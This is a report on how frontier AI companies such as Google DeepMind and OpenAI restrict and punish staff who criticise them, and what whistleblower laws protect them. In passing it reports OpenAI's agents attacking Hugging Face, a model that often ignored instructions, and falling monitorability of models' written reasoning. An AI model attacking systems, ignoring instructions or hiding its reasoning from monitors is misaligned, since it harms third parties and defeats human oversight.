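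She resigned on 20 October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, stressed that the engineer had left over existing military work rather than speculative fears about AI. She then told the BBC that her contract in principle forbade her from ever criticising Google, but that she had decided to do so anyway. She told Breese that she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different". A lifetime clause leaves a former employee open to a claim for damages over anything she says about the company, even years after she leaves.

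Liguori could make her case without revealing much, because journalists had already reported on both military agreements. Her criticism, like the first version of the post about the early release, was an opinion about public facts. A colleague worried about an unpublished safety test would also have had to break the confidentiality agreement to raise the concern publicly. According to Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026), Liguori did make the employment contract itself public.

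Liguori was one of two DeepMind researchers who resigned that month over Google's military work. Their departures led British colleagues to look for the same clause in their own contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). Dozens of people discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026), from the Polish technology site Spider's Web, reports that some criticised it openly and others posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *1984*. The two employees who spoke to The Washington Post did so anonymously because they feared retaliation. One of them said that if the clause is not enforceable, "then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

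A Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson told the newspaper that Google had recently changed its contracts for new employees so that the ban ends when they leave. Google also pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

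Staff wanted Google to remove the clause from existing contracts too, because an executive's assurance still left them unsure what they could say in public (International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026)). Their caution was reasonable, since a researcher who leaves in 2027 and wants to write a critical book in 2035 would be relying on the word of an executive who may have left, and management may have changed its mind. OpenAI had gone further in 2024 by writing to its former employees to release them. British law determines whether a court would hold Google to its assurance, or would have enforced the clause at all.

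Neither concession does much for people who still work at DeepMind. The new contracts seem to drop only the extension of the ban, so new recruits would still be forbidden to disparage Google while they are employed. The assurance covers only criticism made after someone has left. Current researchers, who have the most up-to-date knowledge, are therefore in much the same position as before if they want to warn the public about a model in development.

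The old contracts may soon change. Steinhorn reported on 1 December that Google was looking to amend them retroactively, but she gave no date or wording. Her article is sympathetic to the staff, who were about to vote on forming a union. The report is still plausible, because the vote gives Google a motive to settle the matter.

The number of people under the lifetime clause is also unknown. The proposed union would represent about 1,200 DeepMind employees in London, which is a rough guide to how many current staff there could be affected, but the clause would also bind former employees.

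Liguori told Steinhorn that no other frontier lab has such a restrictive clause. That may be true today, but it would not have been before May 2024. Until then, OpenAI's ban also lasted for life, and it put people's equity at risk. Companies rarely publish their contracts, so she can't have checked them all.

People also disagree about what counts as disparagement. "Criticism is not disparagement," Liguori said. She has a point in ordinary English, where to disparage something is to belittle it, and a researcher can explain that a safety test was inadequate without belittling anyone. But Steinhorn described the clause as barring employees from sharing any negative opinion about DeepMind, which makes it less likely that Liguori's distinction applies to the contract she signed. The distinction would still make a good rule, and Google could adopt it by allowing reasoned criticism and forbidding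 only abuse or knowing falsehoods.

A non-disparagement clause is a poor remedy for mistaken criticism, because it forbids well-founded criticism too. Spider's Web rightly pointed out that criticising an employer does not make an employee impartial. Employees may misjudge a risk or know only part of the story. But the company can answer a mistaken critic in public, and it has far more information than the critic does.

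### DeepMind's non-compete clauses

A DeepMind researcher who leaves may also have to wait before joining another AI company. In April 2025, former employees told Business Insider that DeepMind routinely enforced non-compete clauses of up to 12 months and kept paying salaries during that time (HR Grapevine's *Google gives departing AI staff up to a year's paid leave*, 2025). The length depended partly on how long people had worked there and how important they were to the company. Two of the former employees said six months was common, including for some people who had worked on Gemini, and that senior researchers had received a full year (heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*).

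Google said that its contracts were standard for the industry and that it used non-competes selectively, to protect legitimate interests. It has a clear interest in delaying moves to rivals, because a researcher can't forget how Gemini was trained, even if they keep to a confidentiality agreement, and it would be hard to prove which ideas they had brought with them. After six months or a year, much of that knowledge is out of date. DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers also lasts six months, presumably for the same reason.

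But the researcher's knowledge also goes out of date. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, the first widely used model trained to reason at length before answering. Over the next year, DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and others released reasoning models too. A researcher who spent that year on paid leave would have returned to work with no experience of its main technical change. They could have read what the companies published about these models, which was often not much, but could not have run experiments on the largest ones or learned from colleagues who did.

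A long wait before starting a new job also makes people harder to hire. A start-up with 18 months of funding can't sensibly keep a post open for a year. One former DeepMind employee asked Business Insider who would want to sign someone who couldn't start for a year, which they called "forever in AI".

Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that DeepMind staff were contacting him in despair about their notice periods and non-competes. He advised, "don't sign these contracts". Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* pointed out that people who need a steady income can't easily follow this advice. De Freitas also had an interest, because Microsoft competes with Google for researchers. The critics in TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) added that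 non-competes might push researchers abroad. California does not enforce non-competes, while Britain allows reasonable ones, so colleagues in the two places can have very different freedom to leave.

The salary makes the wait bearable for a potential critic, but a researcher who quarrels with DeepMind over safety still can't join a competitor the next month and continue the argument and the work there. Universities and non-profit groups may be open to them sooner, but rarely have the computing power for research on the largest models. A person serving a long notice period is also still an employee, so a ban on criticism that ends with the job would continue until the last day of notice, even under Google's new contracts.

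### Rules on what staff may post

Contracts leave many everyday questions open, such as whether a researcher may reply to a stranger on X who asks if the new model is safe. Companies answer these in social media policies and internal guidelines, which they seldom publish. Outsiders learn about these rules mainly from posts that caused trouble, or from posts that they expected to cause trouble but did not.

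Some staff do criticise their employers under their own names. When Google made an agreement with the Pentagon in spring 2026, Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this". Fortune (2026) reported that he also described terms of the deal, including that Google could not veto how the government used its models. In October 2025 Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, criticised the company on X for sending legal demands to non-profit groups that had opposed it. He began the post by saying it was possibly a risk to his whole career.

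Achiam's remark suggests that even a team leader at OpenAI did not know what the company would tolerate. Such vague rules probably restrain people more than the wording requires, because cautious employees avoid saying anything that might be forbidden. They also let managers overlook one post and punish another that is no more critical.

In February 2025 Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, posted his personal ranking of AI models for programming and placed the unreleased Grok 3 below several of OpenAI's. De Kraker says the company told him that the post confirmed Grok 3's existence and that he had to delete it or lose his job. He resigned. Musk had already talked about Grok 3 in public, so if De Kraker's account is complete, xAI used a rule about confidential information to remove a mildly unflattering opinion.

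Companies also regulate what staff write to one another. In 2019 Google issued guidelines that discouraged employees from disrupting the working day with arguments about politics or the news. Meta went further in late 2022 and told staff not to discuss abortion, elections, gun rights or vaccine effectiveness on its internal platform. Neither set of rules was aimed at research, and any large employer might want similar ones to prevent conflict between colleagues.

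These rules can still restrict criticism of the company's own conduct, because an AI company's contracts are sometimes in the political news. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, Liguori asked to discuss Project Nimbus at a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She began sharing news articles about the project on internal channels instead. She told Breese that Google deleted those containing the word "genocide", citing a policy against "aggressive language". Google ends its public code of conduct by telling employees to speak up if they see something they think isn't right.

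## What happens to researchers who criticise their employer?

Researchers at AI companies criticise their employers in public, whatever their contracts say. The company sometimes tolerates the criticism, and occasionally changes the decision they objected to. In other cases the critic resigns or the company fires them. A researcher whose criticism is tolerated can still be fired soon afterwards. On 11 September 2026 Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that he was quite unhappy with much of what the company did, and very happy that it let him say so. OpenAI had fired him by 1 October.

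The order of events alone does little to show that one caused another. Researchers resign for better jobs as well as on principle. A company may already have planned the change that a petition asked for, or may dismiss a critic for an unrelated reason.

### Criticism that companies tolerated

Korbak's post was one of many that month. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and other security incidents followed. The day before Korbak's post, his colleague Mikita Balesni wrote that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), people were speculating about why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic felt able to speak so freely.

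Joshua Achiam thought his 2025 post about OpenAI's legal demands might put his career at risk. He kept his job and later became the company's chief futurist.

Companies seem to tolerate general warnings more readily than specific complaints. A post saying that AI might kill everyone applies to every frontier lab, so it gives customers no reason to switch to a rival. Benjamin De Kraker's ranking of xAI's unreleased model was much milder, but it compared products, and by his account xAI would not tolerate it. This pattern would make commercial sense, but there are too few cases to establish it.

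Outsiders can see that a critic still has a job, but not whether the critic missed a promotion, received less equity or lost a place on an important project. Pressure not to publish can also work without anyone losing their job. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and said the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

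### When companies changed their minds

The clearest changes have been to the contracts. OpenAI dropped its lifelong ban on criticism within a week of Vox's first report, so the publicity very probably caused the change. OpenAI, and later Anthropic, gave up little by dropping such clauses. Staff have found it harder to change what a company sells, or to whom.

Google's staff changed the company's policy by protesting in 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it promised not to build AI for weapons. The evidence that the protest led to these decisions is unusually good, because Gizmodo reported that the head of Google's cloud business had told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company.

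Google removed the promise from its AI principles in February 2025. In 2026 more than 600 staff wrote to Sundar Pichai to oppose military use of the company's AI, and Alex Turner and others campaigned inside the company. Google made its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. Nearly 5% of the roughly 85,000 people then at Google's parent company supported the 2018 letter, while 600 people are about 0.3% of its present workforce of roughly 190,000. By 2026 Google's rivals were competing for military contracts, and managers had less reason to fear that researchers would leave for a company that refused such work. This may have mattered more than the smaller number of signatories.

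Staff have the most power when they can credibly threaten to leave together. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought back Sam Altman. He returned within five days of his dismissal. Investors and Microsoft were pressing for the same result, so the letter was not the only cause, but the board would have had only about 70 employees left if everyone who signed had gone. The staff were also defending their chief executive and a pending sale of their shares, whereas a safety petition that asks a company to slow down lowers the value of its signatories' equity.

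In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to let staff criticise them over risks, to set up anonymous channels for concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. All four signatories then working at OpenAI were anonymous. In the two weeks before the letter, OpenAI had withdrawn its non-disparagement terms and announced a new Safety and Security Committee, so the letter can't have caused either step, though it may have made them harder to reverse.

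The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of 2026 was far larger, with over 1,000 signatories, including 394 OpenAI employees. It popularised a term that Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, had coined for controlling the speed of AI development. Several company decisions from the same period fit its aims. On 12 September Altman publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. OpenAI also cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, a model that often ignored instructions. At the end of the month, several companies signed a voluntary safety pledge at the White House.

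There is little evidence that the petition caused any of these. The attack on Hugging Face had already given OpenAI a strong reason to invite outside checks. A model that ignores instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI described Astra 6.1 as unreliable. The White House pledge followed a meeting with President Trump, and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic. The petition may have helped managers who already favoured caution to win arguments inside their companies, but only people involved in those arguments could say.

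Signing a letter has generally been safer than physical protest. In April 2024 Google fired about 50 employees over sit-ins against Project Nimbus, its cloud contract with Israel, saying they had disrupted its offices. A year later Microsoft fired Ibtihal Aboussad, an engineer in its AI division, after she interrupted an executive's speech to protest against the company's work for the Israeli military. That September Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit. It credited a Guardian investigation, which had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, and did not say that Aboussad had influenced the decision.

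### Jacob Coxon and other resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and gave up equity in the company by leaving. The Straits Times quoted his warning that the leading labs were "gaming with our lives" by racing to develop ever more powerful models.

That sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe, since a person who thought the danger remote would have had a good financial reason to stay, but it doesn't make his estimate of the danger more accurate. He had seen two of the competing companies from the inside, which is better evidence that he understood the race. His public case didn't depend on a secret document or a particular act of wrongdoing, so he could make it without breaking a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's 2024 promise on non-disparagement terms also covered safety warnings like his.

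Evan Hubinger and another researcher still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger is well known for research on how AI systems might deceive the people who train them, and he has led an Anthropic team that looks for flaws in the company's safety methods. Their support is a better test of Anthropic's tolerance than the resignation, because both still depended on the company for their pay and access to its models. Neither is publicly known to have suffered for speaking up.

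Anthropic could tolerate this criticism fairly easily. The company often says that advanced AI is dangerous and that competition makes caution harder, so two employees who agreed with a warning about the race were close to its official position. Anthropic would find it harder to tolerate an employee who publicly accused it of misreporting a safety test.

At OpenAI, Wang also responded to Coxon's resignation, writing that it was hard to overstate the danger of speeding towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI dismissed her within weeks, but denies that her speaking out had anything to do with it.

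Earlier, in February 2026, Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after two years. She wrote in The New York Times that she had deep reservations about its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, because it could lead the company to manipulate users. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* also summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plan to allow erotica. OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The same week, an OpenAI engineer posted that he finally felt the existential threat AI was posing, and alluded to widespread job losses.

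Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter in which he wrote that "the world is in peril". According to 10News, he also suggested that it had become hard to ensure that the organisation's principles guided its actions. Unlike Hitzig, who objected to a policy that anyone could see, Sharma described a general tension without naming a decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so readers had little to check.

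### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI confirmed that it had "parted ways with three individuals" but did not name them. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work". The Straits Times reported that the alleged violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

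That organisation was METR, an independent non-profit. OpenAI had brought it in to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was its technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Balesni also worked on the investigation and that Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. METR published a detailed report in late August.

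All three had also worked on or written about monitoring advanced models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to notice a harmful plan. This safeguard fails if the written text stops reflecting how the model reaches its answer, or if a new design lets the model reason without words. Researchers call the ability to monitor a model through its reasoning "monitorability". Korbak had been investigating why it dropped in OpenAI's Astra models, and Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it.

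On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that answers the allegations one by one. They say that Korbak did his best to follow the company's policies on outside contacts at the time. They add that OpenAI was writing rules for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way, and that METR needed close communication to trust what it was told. They also say that Balesni discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

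The allegation against Wang was different. OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email so that she could help with recruiting. According to the letter, she later asked IT to remove the access, but it didn't, and the executive's messages kept appearing in the same inbox as hers. She opened a sensitive message by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again.

The three also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about a technique behind Astra that might make models harder to monitor. They said they had no motive, because the article had damaged their efforts to agree limits on such designs with other companies. Rumours at OpenAI also linked them to the sharing of a board-level memo, but they said nobody had raised this with them.

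OpenAI gave few details in reply. On 9 October it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not link them to METR or Hugging Face.

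Korbak said he was told, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. A tenured professor could have expected written charges and a hearing.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the policies were clear. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the rules that applied in August, with the secret parts removed. If a written rule required approval for each document sent to METR, and Korbak ignored it, the dismissal would look much more reasonable. If OpenAI wrote the rule in September, he would have a strong complaint. The company could easily check Wang's account, since her requests to IT should still exist. Balesni's account depends more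 on what executives said to him, and executives can support a project without agreeing to everything shared on its behalf.

Less is known about how their colleagues reacted. Forlini described a continuing debate inside the company, and OpenAI sent staff an internal memo. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the firings had made former co-workers "afraid to speak", and that everyone at OpenAI was now "left guessing where the line is". They had an interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for the firings, because researchers who exchange documents with METR every week now know that doing so can get them fired, but not which documents are off limits.

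The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors access and to state clearly how staff may work with them. It also asked the company not to use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR.

### The dismissals of 2024

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on safety, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner gave his account that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Izmailov has not given a detailed public account.

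He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its model weights and technical secrets from foreign spies, particularly Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he shared it with members of the board. By his account, as summarised by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, the human resources department then called his concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board.

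The leak OpenAI cited involved a different document, in which Aschenbrenner had written down ideas about preparing for artificial general intelligence. He sent it to three outside researchers for comment about six months before the company fired him. He said he had removed anything sensitive, and that the passage OpenAI objected to mentioned planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, a timescale he considered already public. Investigators also asked him about his views on safety and about the Superalignment team's loyalty to the company. By his account, OpenAI told him it would have warned him about the leak instead of firing him if he had not written the security memo.

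If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed him partly for telling its board about a risk. The company told The New York Times in July 2024 that the security concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Nobody has published a recording or letter that shows which account is right. Both could be partly true if a manager mentioned the memo as an example of poor judgement and Aschenbrenner heard it as the deciding reason.

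Aschenbrenner and Balesni both shared documents with outsiders who worked on safety, both said they had removed the sensitive parts, and both believed they were following the company's customs. But Aschenbrenner had asked outsiders for comments on his own initiative, whereas OpenAI had assigned Korbak to deal with METR. Korbak therefore has a stronger case that the company punished him for doing his job.

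### Punishment for dissent or for a leak?

In some cases, the employee has clearly leaked internal material. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible-AI organisation, came to believe in 2022 that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. He published a transcript of his conversations with it, and Google fired him that July for breaking its rules on product information.

Outsiders can seldom check so easily. A company that describes the leaked information may reveal the secret it wants to protect, and a dismissed employee who publishes the documents to prove their innocence may break their confidentiality agreement. Safety researchers are especially likely to face both accusations. Their work gives them reasons to worry, and much of it involves talking to outside evaluators, academics and colleagues at other companies, so they have many chances to say too much.

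Even proof that a researcher broke a rule would not establish why the company dismissed them, because companies can enforce rules selectively. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 researchers criticise it in public, and a fifth of each group (20 critics and 180 others) mishandles information in some minor way each year. If the company investigates half of the critics but only 5% of the others, and dismisses everyone it catches, it will dismiss ten critics and nine others. All 19 will have broken the rule, but critics will be ten times as likely to lose their jobs (10% a year, compared with 1% for everyone else).

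Only OpenAI has the records needed to detect this. An outsider would need to know how the company treated people who broke the same rule but had never criticised it. It would also help to know whether the investigation began with the leak to The Information or with Korbak's post.

Public criticism alone does not explain why OpenAI fired these three. Hundreds of its employees signed the pacing petition, and many said alarming things on X, but the company is not known to have dismissed them for it. Balesni, quoted by ABC News, believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests" as a corporation. An effort to make several companies promise not to use certain model designs could harm OpenAI far more than an alarming post on X.

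Managers may also have seen no difference between the two offences. To someone responsible for protecting trade secrets, a researcher who regularly discusses the company's weaknesses with outsiders is a security risk, however good the motive. If so, OpenAI could sincerely deny that it had punished anyone for raising concerns, even as Korbak sincerely said that it had punished him for safety work.

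### Cases that leave no record

In her post about the dismissals, Wang wrote that the three were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". She may be right, but the public record doesn't reliably show how many others there were, because it mostly covers people who were willing, and could afford, to argue with a rich company under their own names.

Published cases don't include researchers who decide to keep quiet, or those who complained to a manager, got a worse project and found another job. Some successes are missing too. If a researcher tells a manager that a safety test is flawed and the manager fixes it the same week, neither has any reason to tell a reporter. Published cases could therefore make companies look harsher or more tolerant than they are.

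Disputes that end in a settlement are particularly hard to count. Many American employers require staff to take complaints to private arbitration instead of court, and settlements commonly bar both sides from discussing the terms. A researcher who threatens to sue over a dismissal and accepts six months' pay may then announce on LinkedIn that they are starting something new, without mentioning the dispute.

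## What does the law protect?

In the United States, the First Amendment right to free speech limits what governments may do, so it doesn't protect employees from a private employer. A professor at the University of California, Berkeley has some protection because the state employs her, but a scientist at OpenAI has none against the company. A Connecticut statute extends the right to private employees, except where their speech disrupts their work, but no frontier lab has its headquarters in that state.

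No general American or British law gives an employee the right to publish research. A researcher who posts a company paper without permission may break her contract and infringe her employer's copyright.

The law gives more protection to whistleblowers, people who report suspected wrongdoing or danger to a manager, a regulator or the public. Whistleblowing statutes generally forbid employers to punish someone for giving certain kinds of information to certain people. They rarely protect someone who discloses a finding that is merely embarrassing. For example, an economist whose company shelves a study of job losses has usually seen nothing illegal or dangerous to anyone's health.

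### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), a law written for frontier labs. Its whistleblower protections took effect on 1 January 2026 (CalMatters, 2025). The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

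As of January 2026, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Others have probably passed it since, because training runs keep growing. But companies rarely publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't always tell which ones the law covers.

The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include deaths caused by a model that has escaped control, and theft of a model's weights that leads to injury or loss of property. LawAI points out that a broad reading covers anyone who works on information security, since they help to prevent such thefts. A narrow reading might cover only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. No court is known to have settled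 the question, so a researcher on the edge of the definition would have to risk reporting before she knew whether the law protected her.

The definition was narrower than some supporters of the bill had wanted. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* attributes the narrower definition to late concessions. Opponents had objected strongly to the early drafts, but Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the outlet he couldn't recall the details of the late amendments.

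A covered employee may report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

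Many serious dangers fall outside this definition. If a chatbot contributed to hundreds of suicides, one at a time, they would not count because they would not be a single incident. A cyberattack that a person directs does not count, however large. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the right kind of event, but an employee who warned of it beforehand would have been protected only if they had reasonable cause to expect harm on the required scale. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the same attack to show how uncertain the protection of such a warning would have been.

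A covered employee may also report a breach of the Act's transparency rules. In either case, she may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The Act does not protect her if she tells a journalist, an outside evaluator such as METR, or the public. The company may not use a contract to prevent the reports the Act allows. A confidentiality agreement therefore can't lawfully stop her from taking a document to the Attorney General, but it can still stop her from giving it to a newspaper.

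The larger companies must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share reports with directors and officers at least quarterly. An officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it this way.

If the company punishes her, she can sue. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons anyway. This rule helps when the parties dispute the motive, as they do over OpenAI's October 2026 dismissals (Huo 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). A lawsuit could also force a company to produce records of how it treated other people who broke the same rule.

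A judge can order temporary relief before the trial if there is reasonable cause to think the company broke the law, and must consider whether punishing the employee would frighten colleagues into silence. A plaintiff who wins can recover her legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation by LawAI's account, which a company with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about every ten minutes.

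### Other Californian protections

Researchers who are not covered employees under SB 53 can rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which applies to employees in every industry. It protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe the employer has broken a law or regulation and reports it to a government agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague able to investigate. The two laws have similar rules on proof. Contractors, who often test models for AI companies, generally have no protection under either law.

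Until 2026, this statute was of little use to most safety researchers, because dangerous AI was seldom illegal. SB 53 changed that by making several kinds of concealment illegal. Large companies must now publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and they must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Any employee, including an engineer on an unrelated product, can therefore report that the company skipped a test its framework required.

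For this reason, calling SB 53's protections an "illusion" is too harsh. But the general statute protects employees most when their company has made precise promises. An engineer can easily tell when a company has broken a promise to run a particular test before every release, but a promise to "take appropriate measures" is much harder to break. Companies therefore have a reason to write their frameworks loosely.

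California also directly restricts clauses that stop staff from speaking out. An employer there can't make staff sign away the right to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. A severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause must say that they keep this right, and they must get at least five business days to consider it. A clause can still forbid criticism of lawful conduct, which includes much of what AI researchers complain about.

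The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 exempts people from trade-secret liability when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exemption doesn't clearly cover disclosures about dangerous conduct that is legal.

### Complaints made together

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees, including those without a union, the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". This right covers two researchers who jointly complain about pay, hours or discipline, and they may take the complaint to the press. The Act usually doesn't protect a researcher who acts alone, unless she speaks for others or is trying to organise them.

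The complaint also has to concern the workers' interests as employees. A letter from OpenAI staff asking for clear rules on contact with outside auditors would have a good claim to protection, because they can lose their jobs for breaking those rules. A petition to slow the development of AI would have a weaker claim. In a 1953 case, the Supreme Court allowed a television company to dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets criticising the quality of its programmes. The technicians were in a pay dispute, but the leaflets didn't mention it, and the Court treated the leaflets as disloyal attacks on the company's product. A researcher who calls a model unsafe without connecting the criticism to anyone's working conditions risks the same result.

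The Act excludes supervisors, including anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees for the employer. This depends on a person's duties rather than their job title, so a "member of technical staff" who runs a team may be a supervisor, while a highly paid scientist who works alone may not be. The courts also exclude managers who make company policy. In 1980 the Supreme Court held that the professors at Yeshiva University in New York were managers because they largely controlled its academic affairs. Their part in faculty governance, which supports academic freedom, therefore excluded them from the Act's protection.

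Employees enforce the Act by complaining to the National Labor Relations Board, which can order a company to reinstate them and pay their lost wages but can't fine it. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the Board held that an employer may not even offer ordinary employees a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism. That ruling would cover many of the exit agreements AI companies have used, though not those offered to supervisors. But the Board's majority tends to change with the presidency, and new majorities often reverse old rulings. For most of 2025, the Board had too few members to decide cases.

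### Reports to the securities regulator

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, prohibits impeding anyone from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The rule applies to private as well as publicly traded companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing staff give up any right to whistleblower awards. The awards are 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects when penalties exceed $1 million.

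In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that its non-disparagement terms made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. The SEC usually keeps its investigations confidential, and it is not known to have penalised OpenAI.

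If the agreements said what the complaint alleged, they probably broke the rule even if OpenAI never used them against anybody. The SEC has fined other companies for the wording alone.

The rule covers only securities law, so a safety researcher has to connect the danger to investors. She might do so if the company told investors that a model had passed its safety tests when it had failed. Someone who reports to the SEC and then loses her job can sue for reinstatement and double back pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects staff at listed companies, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress.

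### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a bipartisan bill that would, and the Senate sent it to its health, education and labour committee (U.S. Senate, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Twenty-two organisations wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Office of Senator Chuck Grassley, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). The bill had gone no further by early June 2026, according to the bill tracker LegisLetter (*S. 1792*).

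That month Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still considering additions to that bill on 3 December, The Washington Sun reported. Neither the original whistleblower bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The bill would protect people who report a violation of law or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths, so the bill would cover many warnings that SB 53 does not. Sayidali and colleagues note that the same standard has protected federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. Workers could go to Congress, the Justice Department or a manager, and those who faced retaliation could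 win reinstatement and double back pay. The proposals would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration. The version in the defence bill would also protect contractors.

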